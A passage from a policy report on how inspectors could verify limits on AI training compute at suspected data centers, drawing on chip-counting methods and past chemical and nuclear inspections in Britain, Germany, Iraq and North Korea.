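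Labels are easy to swap, but some chips, including the H100, contain a secret cryptographic key that can sign a message to prove the chip's identity. A state that extracted the key could make another device pass for that chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state with physical possession of them.

Inspectors would also have to work out how many H100-equivalents an unfamiliar chip is worth. A manufacturer in the host country might understate its chip's performance. Baker and colleagues propose comparing such a chip with known ones, or stripping it layer by layer and scanning each layer under a microscope. The second method is more precise, but it destroys the chip and requires a well-equipped laboratory. To make the result credible, inspectors could borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires at least two approved laboratories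 to analyze any sample that inspectors send off site. For chips, each government could insist on including a laboratory it trusted.

### Following the cables

Inspectors would look for the dense cabling between cabinets that training requires, and for a thick bundle of optical fiber leaving the building, which may mean that the chips also work with others elsewhere. A state could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run among several small sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such splitting will reduce efficiency only slightly. If so, a building with 2,000 chips could be part of a much larger training run. The inspectors couldn't follow a cable beyond the site, but its direction might help the requesting state choose which building to inspect next.

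The speed of the links also limits how the operator can use the chips. During training, groups of chips must exchange corrections to the model after every step, whereas chips that only answer written questions send out little more than text. For a model with 70 billion internal numbers, one set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes at the commonly used two bytes per number. A connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second can transfer that in 1.4 seconds, but an ordinary one-gigabit office line takes almost 19 minutes.

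Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links outside it. The groups could run models that answer written questions, but could not efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and physical checks, without reading any code. However, the slow links would hinder permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections might make the limit useless. Inspectors also can't establish from a visit that the links were slow before they came, since the host could have removed the fast cables the previous day.

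### Examining what the chips compute

The simplest way to learn what the chips are doing is to read the programs and logs. This needs no new technology, but it can expose the code, the data and the models, which Scher and Thiergart think might one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that the chips were running the code they were reading. With several days' notice, an operator could replace a forbidden training run with something innocent.

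Some explanations are easy to test. If the host says the machines were mining cryptocurrency, it can produce the solutions they found, which anyone can check quickly.

Researchers have proposed checking AI training by repeating parts of it. The operator keeps a record of the run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model from different stages. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats each one from the saved copy at its start. The result should closely match the next saved copy, and the computer reports only whether it does. An operator might forge a record that passes this test without having done the training. Baker and colleagues list further checks against forgery but say it is unclear which would be sufficient.

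Even a genuine record covers only the work that the operator chose to declare. Inspectors also need to know whether the chips had time for anything else. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and one version uses the following formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose 10,000 H100s have been available for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator documents 10^25 operations of permitted work. At 40 percent utilization, that work takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and leaves less than 4 percent of the time unexplained. At 50 percent, it takes only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the training limit in the draft treaty. Inspectors could therefore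 miss a forbidden run if they assume too low a utilization, or accuse an honest operator with inefficient software if they assume too high a figure.

Sensors could provide more evidence because training often draws power in a different pattern from other work. An operator could disguise the pattern, though training might then take 20 percent longer. Scher and Thiergart think disguising it would be harder if inspectors first recorded the chips' power draw while watching them run approved code, then compared later readings with that record. This would suit continued monitoring of a site better than a single visit.

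Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, would reveal more about the work itself. But they could keep only samples, because the full traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that how to establish from such data that a cluster had run only the declared work was an unsolved problem.

Another idea is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates for this and other methods. The first two rows are inferences, since those checks use existing equipment.

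| Check | What it helps establish | Feasibility and preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring rooms against the plans | Whether the host has left out a room | Possible with ordinary tools |
| Measuring power and cooling | The most chips that could be running | Possible with ordinary tools |
| Counting chips and checking identifiers | How many chips are present | High, under one year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips can't join a large training run | High, under one year |
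| Comparing power patterns with a recorded baseline | That the chips are still doing approved work | High, under two years |
| Repeating parts of a recorded run | That the run happened as declared | Medium, one to five years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | What each chip does from then on | Medium, two to five years |

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly judged that rules on what data centers compute could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort.

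Even with that effort, covert sites would remain a special problem, because taps and secure processors can't record what happened before they were installed, and a secret operator has no reason to keep records that outsiders can test. Inspectors at the building with the 10,000 chips could restrict what happened there afterward, but they would depend largely on whatever logs the operator had kept and what the engineers were willing to say to learn about its past.

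It is much easier to make sure that prohibited work doesn't continue. The host can cut the main and backup power, and the inspectors can confirm with a meter or a thermal camera that the chips are off. This works with existing equipment and reveals almost no sensitive information, but it also stops any legal work on the same machines.

### Instruments that both sides can trust

Neither side has much reason to trust the other's devices. The host may fear that the inspectors' power meter also picks up radio signals or installs malicious software. The inspectors may fear that the host's meter will show 1 MW however much power the cable carries.

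Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate keeps approved equipment in its own custody. The member states jointly approve a list of devices, and the inspectorate calibrates each one and protects it against alteration before the host checks it at the border. If the inspectors need something they haven't brought, they can ask to use the host's equipment. These rules work well enough for a gas detector, but an official could examine a digital power meter at length without noticing an extra function in one of its chips.

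Simple devices avoid much of the problem. A tape measure can't transmit anything. The Convention also requires that someone on site be able to make instant photographic prints, which have no memory where extra data could be hidden.

For more complicated devices, the inspectorate can bring several identical ones and let the host choose among them. If it brings ten, the host might pick one at random for use in the building and take five of the others apart. If all ten contain a hidden transmitter, the host should find it. If only one does, the host has a 50 percent chance of dismantling that device and a 10 percent chance of choosing it for use in the building. Baker and colleagues recommend such random tear-downs, along with simple, published designs that both sides have examined and perhaps developed together.

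This protection works only if the host can recognize a hidden function, which may require scanning a chip layer by layer. That could easily take longer than the inspection. The two sides could instead examine a shared stock of devices in advance, then keep it in a store with two locks so that neither side could open it alone. On site, the inspectors would keep the chosen device in sight or in a sealed case that would show tampering.

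A computer powerful enough to repeat parts of a training run is much too complicated to check this way. For such computers, Baker and colleagues describe splitting custody between the inspectors and the host. The inspectors supply the machines and operate them in an inner room, so they can trust the results. The host controls the space around that room. It blocks radio waves and unauthorized cables, supervises the operators and checks what they carry out, so it can limit what leaves. States would have to build such a facility in advance, and the host would have to allow its data to be sent there.

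Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they don't show each other. In principle, inspectors could use it on the host's own chips. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy tools. But at a covert site the chips belong to the suspect, and Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security several times. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology.

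A device can also protect the host by revealing very little. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors learn nothing about a factory's legal products. An instrument could similarly check a covered cabinet for AI chips and show a red light if it found any or a green light if it didn't. Each answer is one bit of information, so 20 answers would give inspectors 20 bits, whereas the 70-billion-number model in the earlier example takes up more than a trillion.

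The host would also have to know the questions beforehand. If inspectors could choose them as they went along, they might ask whether a room used more than 5 MW, then more than 2.5 MW, and so on. Ten answers would narrow a figure between zero and 10 MW to within about 10 kW.

If an instrument gives only a yes or a no, disputes over its results are hard to resolve. The two sides can test it beforehand on one server known to contain AI chips and another known not to. But if it then indicates AI chips in a covered cabinet and the host says it is faulty, the inspectors have no image or measurement to show other governments. If the cabinet holds no AI chips, the host can settle the dispute by lifting the cover.

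## What trial inspections have shown

As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. Nobody has therefore tested the convention's rules on notice, perimeters and managed access on a government under real suspicion. The main evidence on how such an inspection would go comes from exercises, several of which governments ran to learn what they could tolerate as hosts.

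### Why no state has asked for one

The most favorable explanation for the lack of requests is deterrence. If any member can demand an inspection of any building, governments may decide that hiding chemical weapons isn't worth the risk, which leaves other members no reason to demand one. But there would also be no requests if states were simply afraid to make them.

In Syria, deterrence seems to have failed. The country joined the Convention in 2013, and several governments later accused it of keeping and using chemical weapons. They had the legal right to request a challenge inspection but didn't. A week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, American, British and French forces struck three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead,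 and questions the choice of one of the targets. Syria's allies could not easily have blocked a request, since blocking one takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council.

Political cost probably explains part of this. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) draws on cases from the chemical and biological weapons conventions and concludes that even a formal request for clarification, a much milder step, creates "a very public stage". Negotiators had anticipated this problem. In *Inspections on Request* (1990), Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, described how the original idea of a dramatic last resort had become less confrontational during the talks, and delegates were calling it "inspection on request". The final treaty went back to the word "challenge".

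A requesting state may also fear an inconclusive result. This is a guess, because governments rarely explain why they didn't request an inspection, but the fear would be reasonable. With up to 120 hours between notice and entry, a guilty host could remove the evidence and then use the inspectors' report against its accuser.

States have also had other ways to get facts. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission for alleged chemical attacks in Syria, which it later sent to Douma. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the organization got much better access. OPCW (2026) reports that since March 2025 its staff have visited 20 locations, taken 19 samples and collected roughly 6,000 documents. The Syrian authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Syria may have had a duty to declare at least two of the locations.

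None of that required a challenge inspection, but it happened only after a change of government. A state that suspects a covert compute site can't count on a cooperative host or wait years for one. A yearly quota of challenge inspections might make them politically easier to request if everyone expected states to use their quotas, since a request would no longer amount to a public accusation.

### Six practice inspections in Britain

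Britain was the first country to try out challenge inspections, according to a defense minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. Over two years, the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office held six practice inspections at government sites. They wanted to find out whether Britain could show it was complying with a chemical weapons ban without revealing legitimate secrets, and to share what they learned with the negotiators in Geneva.

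Cooper reports that in some early inspections, inspectors grew frustrated at having to fight for access "inch by inch", especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty. Resisting access to an empty building made the hosts look guilty, so the inspectors became more suspicious and demanded more.

British officials responded by devising random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts offered entry to 20 percent of the bunkers and let the inspectors pick them. The inspectors then waited while staff covered sensitive features inside, with checks that they carried nothing out. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons.

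At another site, where Britain designed and made components for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one very sensitive building into about forty zones, not all of which followed the walls. They again offered access to up to 20 percent of them. They subdivided the most secret zones and offered access to a share of the smaller pieces. The inspectors included a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team still couldn't work out what the building was for or what kinds of material it handled.

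That is fairly good evidence that a prepared host can keep its secrets, but the evidence that inspectors would catch a violation is much weaker. The free choice of zones did not rule out chemical weapons in any of them, although Cooper argues that it "to all intents and purposes precluded" them. As with chips kept in a single room, inspectors would have had only a 20 percent chance of finding shells hidden in one zone, and 4 percent if the hosts had then offered just a fifth of the space within it. A free choice makes hiding weapons risky, but some governments would accept that risk.

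The hosts also shrouded objects, arguing that each was too small to contain anything relevant to the Convention. Whether that argument works for AI chips depends on how many the agreement allows. A cover the size of a desk could not hide 10,000 chips, but it could hide three servers, which would be enough to break a limit of 16 chips.

Cooper advises hosts to decide in advance, for every sensitive site, the least they need to hide. They can then open with a restrictive offer and relax it step by step to that minimum. Relations are usually at their worst during the reception and briefing, and they improve as the host grants reasonable requests. Helping the inspectors is also the quickest way to get them to leave. This advice is sensible, but a guilty host could follow it too, and would benefit greatly because Cooper expects goodwill to make inspectors more considerate in difficult situations.

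### Six hours at a West German depot

In August 1989 West Germany held a trial inspection at an air force ammunition depot, with an officer playing the observer from the challenging state. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a team of two chemical weapons specialists, two safety experts and an expert in how depots work, accompanied by an official escort. The depot covered about 150 hectares and had about 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. Its staff knew of the visit a few days ahead.

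The inspectors asked the commander questions in quick succession, partly to see how he and his staff reacted. The escort rejected questions about guards and staff numbers as irrelevant. The team then asked for every gate but one to be closed, toured the site by bus and walked through the administrative area, where it inspected the medical station, the workshops and the scrapyard. It paid attention to indirect signs such as protective clothing, the treatment of liquid waste and stunted plants. The team spent only a small part of the visit on the ammunition itself and entered just two of the stores. It stopped after about six hours because it expected to learn nothing more.

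The report concludes that inspectors can dispel a suspicion "with sufficient certainty" in this way, without seeing anything sensitive. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the indirect signs, because if one store out of 35 had held chemical shells, two random choices would have found it only about 6 percent of the time. Indirect signs are good evidence when the host hasn't thought about them, but a host that has can lock away the protective suits and water the plants.

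A compute site also has indirect signs, and some, such as the cooling plant, are much harder to remove. The German report calls for records of water and energy use and for skilled staff to be available throughout, and both would help at a suspected data center. It also recommends that inspectors bring their own people to seal exits and check vehicles, since doing this properly at a large site would take considerable time and staff. The trial used only a few inspectors, so a real host could have driven items out while they were asking about the scrapyard.

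The report's main point about the requesting state's observer is that negotiators must define the role precisely, especially how far the observer may go and whether the observer may ask questions. Other governments also held trials. A Soviet paper in the records of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, covers a trial at a military site, and Germany and Britain reported on two joint trials in 1991.

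### Britain and Norway trade places

The most informative exercises on relations between hosts and inspectors concerned nuclear warheads. From 2007, experts from Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, studied how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. In the exercises of December 2008 and June 2009, the two countries swapped roles, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010). Norwegians played the hosts, officials of an invented nuclear power called Torland, and Britons played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's plutonium. VERTIC, a British organization that studies verification, observed the exercises.

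The inspectors used the first visit to get to know the site and agree on what they would do there. Both sides left thinking they had settled most issues. When the inspectors returned in June to follow the bomb through several days of dismantlement, they still had to negotiate many details before they could begin. The two sides argued over floor plans, photographs, serial numbers and measurements of the weapon. Torland made concessions where security wasn't at stake, but it became firmer as the inspectors kept asking for more than the original agreement covered.

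The hosts were also cautious because answers that were harmless individually could become sensitive in combination. The report suggests that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them. That may be wise when there are months to prepare, but at a suspected compute site it would give the host a good excuse to delay.

There were too few escorts, and staff who were supposed to watch the inspectors also had to help them with seals and instruments. Some weren't sure which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. At a compute site, four crews opening servers would need at least four technicians and four escorts on every shift. A host that wanted to slow the count could provide only two escorts.

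The two teams became friendlier during the week. The report says this also happens in real inspections and can build trust, but both sides need to keep some professional distance. At the end, the inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary and had high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

Both teams were confident despite what the report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and in the host's security. None of the measurements could show that the object presented at the start was the declared type of bomb. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. The players also noticed several moments when the host could have diverted material or faked something. According to the report, it is questionable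 whether a host would risk this, since nobody could have predicted those openings. That doubt is reasonable for a host that only takes advantage of chance openings, but a government with a lot to hide could create them, for example by sending too few escorts and then apologizing for the confusion.

Inspectors could not look inside a warhead to confirm what it was, because its design is secret. Inspectors looking for chips would at least avoid this problem, since many AI chips are commercial products and an inspector can open a server and examine one.

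### The same countries with a colder host

In December 2010 Britain and Norway held another trial inspection, this time with Britons as hosts and Norwegians as inspectors, at a low-security building on one of Britain's nuclear weapons sites. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) explains that the planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as though they had no experience of inspections and to react rather than offer help. Several of the Norwegians had worked as inspectors for the OPCW or in nuclear safeguards. The exercise took three days: one for negotiation, one for the visit and one mostly for review.

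The hosts refused to release maps or allow satellite positioning equipment, and they supplied and operated every instrument themselves. They limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing rules on explosives and radiation, though they also wanted a small group because it was easier to control. The 75 minutes covered time anywhere in the building, although the inspectors had assumed it applied only to the room with the weapon container. They therefore spent much of their time changing into protective clothing.

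A similar limit would severely hamper inspection of a server hall. Even the 15-hour random sample of 44 servers would take twelve 75-minute visits, assuming the inspectors lost no time getting in. An AI agreement would need to define when the time limit starts and what counts as "the site" before anyone has a particular building in mind.

Keeping equipment in sight was also difficult. The inspectors chose two sets of seals at random from the hosts' supply, took one away to test and put the other in a clear bag so it would stay visible. Both teams lost sight of the seals at points on the way to the container, even though the hosts had assigned extra escorts. A host that wants to swap a power meter at a compute site will probably get a similar chance.

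The Norwegians met their formal objectives by getting in and seeing the container. But they couldn't identify the routes somebody might have used to remove material, and they had little confidence in their results compared with the earlier exercises. The UK-Norway Initiative takes this to suggest that a cooperative host could raise confidence in the whole process.

The comparison can't establish that, because the exercises differed in more than the host's attitude. The 2009 inspectors had several days and had visited the site before, while the Norwegians had one day and had never visited. The inspectors' confidence also doesn't show whether they were right. The 2010 hosts were secretive but had nothing illegal to hide. A host that did might well be as charming as the 2009 host and leave the inspectors highly confident in the wrong answer. The 2010 paper on the earlier exercises says that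 the field needs a way to measure confidence.

### Larger and newer exercises

The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has run the largest exercises. It held one in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and a bigger one in November and December 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan. There, inspectors with around 150 tonnes of equipment spent about five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometers for signs of an underground explosion. Other experts played officials of Maridia, the invented host state.

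This is good evidence that an international body can move a large team into a remote area and keep it working. It shows little about how quickly a team could deploy, because preparations took about four years and Jordan had volunteered to host. Inspectors at a warehouse would need far less equipment, but they would have to get it there within a day or two.

A smaller trial was more like checking that a suspected compute site is empty. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (UNIDIR, 2023) describes how the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss Armed Forces tested procedures on 8 March 2023 for confirming that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. Earlier warhead exercises had tracked an object that the host admitted having. Confirming absence requires inspectors to consider every hiding place, but it is less intrusive because the host doesn't have to show anyone a weapon.

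### Trials at data centers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes trial inspections of data centers as the last of five steps toward an international AI agency. Before that, national AI safety institutes would test advanced models, work more closely together and agree on common standards, and the agency would begin checking compliance remotely. The on-site trials would cover only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring devices.

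Belfield expects this to take a long time, and notes that the IAEA didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. He also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of the United States and its allies than to include China. Trials under his plan would therefore take place in friendly countries, at known sites run by companies that had agreed to take part. Inspectors could learn how long it takes to open a server or which records a company can safely disclose, but they wouldn't learn much about inspecting a building whose owner denies having any chips.

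Friendly countries could still run a harder test by giving one team a reason to cheat. The design described here is inferred from the earlier exercises and is not Belfield's. An umpire would choose several warehouses and put AI servers in some of them without telling the inspectors which. One team would play the host and earn a reward each time the inspectors left a building without finding the servers hidden there. It would get the same notice as a real host, whether 24 hours or 120, and could use trucks, false walls, slow escorts and forged invoices. Most of the servers could be scrapped ones, since the host mainly has to move and hide them.

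Trials need innocent buildings because inspectors who accused every host would otherwise get a perfect score. Some of these buildings should hold ordinary servers containing real secrets. Afterward, the umpire could ask the inspectors to write down everything they had learned about those secrets, which would test the host's protection better than asking the host whether it was satisfied.

No one has yet measured how much escorts hinder inspectors, so the organizers should also run some inspections without them and compare the results. If, for example, inspectors working alone found the chips in nearly every building that held them, but in only 60 percent when host officials accompanied them, negotiators would have a rough estimate of the effect.

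Measuring that chance takes many attempts. The British program held six practice inspections. If inspectors searched six buildings with hidden chips and found the chips every time, the true detection rate could still be as low as 61 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They would need 17 successes in a row to rule out a rate below 83 percent, the minimum that the requesting state needed in the earlier example. That would require many exercises, especially if organizers added perhaps as many buildings without chips, but they could reuse the buildings and servers and wouldn't have to keep bomb designs from the participants.

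Even a well-paid host team would be weaker than a government. It couldn't threaten a technician's family, order a power company to alter its records or spend three years building a basement to hide computers in. If inspectors often failed against such a team, negotiators would have good reason to change the rules. But frequent success wouldn't show that inspectors could catch a real state, which might hide a site better.

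## Suspected sites inspected with host officials present: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq, North Korea and Iran were each accused of running secret weapons programs, and each at some point let outsiders into a disputed site with its own officials present. These governments had bulldozers, secret police and years to prepare, conditions that no inspection exercise can reproduce. Wars, defections and a stolen archive have since revealed much of what they were hiding, so the inspectors' conclusions can often be checked. None of these inspections involved a compute site or followed the chemical weapons rules.

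### Iraq's escorts after 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Both had the right to go anywhere at any time. Iraqi officials, whom the inspectors called minders, went with them.

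In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military base for several days while crews removed equipment that satellites had spotted. The inspectors caught up with the equipment at Fallujah on 28 June as it was leaving on trucks, and photographed it while soldiers fired over their heads. The photographs showed parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets, and Iraq admitted to the program in July. Calutron magnets are several meters across and have few other uses, so photographing the trucks was almost as good as an inspection, but a truck loaded with crated servers would look like any other delivery.

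In July 1992, inspectors who believed that the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad held weapons documents waited outside for more than two weeks, then left because they no longer felt safe. Another team entered at the end of the month, under a compromise that kept Americans out of the building, and found nothing relevant. Iraq may have removed the documents, or they may never have been there. The inspectors could not tell which, because paper, like chips, leaves no trace when it is removed.

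Iraq hid the purpose of Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, for longer. It said the plant made animal feed, and inspectors visited several times from 1991 without proving otherwise. The case against Iraq came largely from trade records, which showed that it had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and it revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Inspectors learned more from foreign suppliers' records than from the visits, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find a compute site through its purchases of chips and chillers.

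### Diplomats in the presidential sites

By late 1997 Iraq was refusing to open eight "presidential sites", compounds of palaces, offices and guesthouses where inspectors thought it might be hiding weapons material or documents. The United States prepared air strikes. On 23 February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad that promised inspectors unrestricted access and required them to respect Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors and watch both sides.

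The first entry came 31 days later. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998) contains two accounts of the entries, one by Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN official who led the diplomats, and one by Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, who led the inspectors. There were 20 diplomats, from countries including China, Russia and the United States, and about 71 inspectors.

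The inspectors looked into roughly 1,000 buildings in eight days. With three entry teams and a ten-hour day, that is about 14 minutes per building, including travel between them. They were conducting a "baseline survey" of the buildings' locations and purposes, and Duelfer stressed that the team was not searching for weapons.

Duelfer found that Iraq had evacuated all the sites, which it explained as a precaution against air strikes, and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Dhanapala's account covers the disagreements over maps and helicopters in some detail but doesn't mention that the buildings were empty. He and his colleagues had come to observe how the two sides treated each other, and they reported favorably on that. Someone who read only the diplomats' part would have had a much better impression of the visit's value as an inspection.

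Iraqi minders often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one or more, and their cars stretched some convoys beyond a kilometer. Inspectors sometimes asked them to wait outside because the crowd made it hard to work. However, the most senior Iraqis also sped up inspections. A deputy prime minister, the oil minister and Saddam Hussein's secretary attended most of the visits and could settle disputes on the spot. When nobody could find a key, the hosts were often willing to break down the door, even a steel one. A host observer at a compute site would need similar authority, because a junior official would have to phone for instructions.

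The diplomats also had a mixed effect. Dhanapala reported that they helped to clear up misunderstandings, and Iraq might not have opened the sites without them. But Duelfer described cases in which diplomats argued with the inspectors on Iraq's behalf, and he suspected Iraq of raising false issues to put his team on the defensive. When Iraq objected to aerial photography, it bypassed him and appealed to Annan, who eventually backed the inspectors. If Annan had given way, Iraq would have taken every later objection to him too.

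Iraq also claimed that inspectors could not enter a building without a diplomat. The agreed procedures contained no such rule, but Duelfer went along with it because he had plenty of diplomats and the inspection was not a surprise. He warned that the rule would cause trouble on a surprise inspection, when several teams must move at once and the diplomats may have to fly in first. Negotiators of an AI agreement who wanted neutral witnesses could avoid this problem by stating that inspectors need not wait for the witnesses before entering.

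Iraq and UNSCOM immediately disagreed about what the visits meant. An Iraqi statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute claimed the result had been "zero" because the allegations were false, but the visitors had not been looking for weapons and Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Iraq also insisted it had agreed to only a limited number of visits, while UNSCOM thought it had won continuing access. UNSCOM is not publicly known to have made a surprise visit to any of the eight sites before its work in Iraq ended that December.

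### The charge of spying

Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's presence to listen to Iraqi military and security communications. UNSCOM had itself eavesdropped, with equipment and experts lent by governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding things. But according to the reports, American agents had also collected information for their own purposes without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The US government maintained that it had been helping the inspectors.

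The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The bombing and the spying reports gave Iraq a plausible reason to refuse inspectors, even if it was also hiding something. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which paid its own staff instead of relying on employees lent by governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectorate tips but get no raw information back. Under the same rule, a state requesting an AI inspection could hand over a satellite image of a suspicious building but would receive only the finding about chips. Having an observer from that state at the inspection would make the rule harder to keep.

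### Right but not believed, 2002–2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to comply and abolished the special rules for presidential sites. With American troops gathering nearby, Iraq began letting inspectors in very quickly. In early December they arrived without notice at the Sijood palace in Baghdad, one of the eight sites the 1998 rules had covered, and got in within minutes. Between 27 November 2002 and mid-March 2003 UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, while the IAEA looked for signs of a nuclear program.

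Minders still followed the teams, but Blix told the Security Council in February that access had almost always been prompt and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where the inspectors would go. Private interviews were harder to get. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for one, and only ten had agreed to its terms.

The inspectors found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew farther than the Council allowed. Iraq began to destroy the missiles under their supervision. The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and showed that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. UNMOVIC also visited sites that foreign intelligence services had recommended. Blix later said his teams had found anything in only three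 of those cases, and never weapons of mass destruction.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country and questioned captured officials and scientists. Its main report came out in 2004 under Duelfer, who had led the inspectors into the palaces. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and that it had no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons. The accompanied inspectors had therefore been largely right about Iraq's weapons stocks, the most important question before the war. The report also found that Saddam Hussein wanted to restart some programs once sanctions ended, and that Iraq had hidden some missile work.

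They failed to persuade Washington, partly because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years. It also couldn't fully document what it had destroyed, so even Blix would not say that it had no weapons. American officials also read signs of innocence as signs of concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite images of a munitions site that he said Iraq had cleaned up before an inspection. Blix replied that the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine. If the building with the 10,000 chips had been an innocent warehouse, a few trucks leaving shortly before an inspection could have started the same argument.

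### North Korea's two waste sites

In May 1992, North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including a small quantity of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and found that the two did not come from the same operation. In a briefing reproduced in IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. There had to be more waste and more plutonium, but the samples couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

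One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly when somebody last separated the plutonium. The IAEA's analyses pointed to several separations, while North Korea had declared only one.

Inspectors then wanted to see two places near the plutonium plant that might hold the missing waste. On 14 September 1992 two IAEA officials visited one of them with North Korean permission. They saw what their hosts called a one-storey building, with some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction later showed that it had a lower floor, which landscaping had hidden. Images of the other place showed workers covering what looked like a waste store with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

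The visit to the building resembled the host-controlled tour described earlier, and it would have misled the IAEA if nobody had kept the old pictures. An AI inspectorate would also want images of a suspect building taken during its construction, because a server hall can be hidden under a floor where visitors have no reason to look for it.

North Korea refused to let anyone return or take samples. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea argued that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not ignore what it knew. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the usual declared places. It had never before used this power against an undeclared site. It offered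 to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations.

A former inspector recalls in a PNNL training interview that the sequence of satellite images persuaded the board, but the images did not get inspectors into the building. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production and postponed the question of the two sites, and the IAEA never got its samples. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Outside analysts still study the area from above, and 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported a truck in December 2024 beside Building 500, which is usually identified as the building with the hidden floor.

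In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel rods whose composition would have shown how its reactor had run in earlier years. Blix warned, in a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), that the chance to select and secure the right rods would be lost "within days". North Korea kept unloading, and the IAEA lost its best way of reconstructing the reactor's history because nobody could tell any longer where in the reactor each rod had been. Server logs could lose their value just as quickly if an operator mixed up drives or overwrote dates.

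### Bargaining over Kumchang-ri

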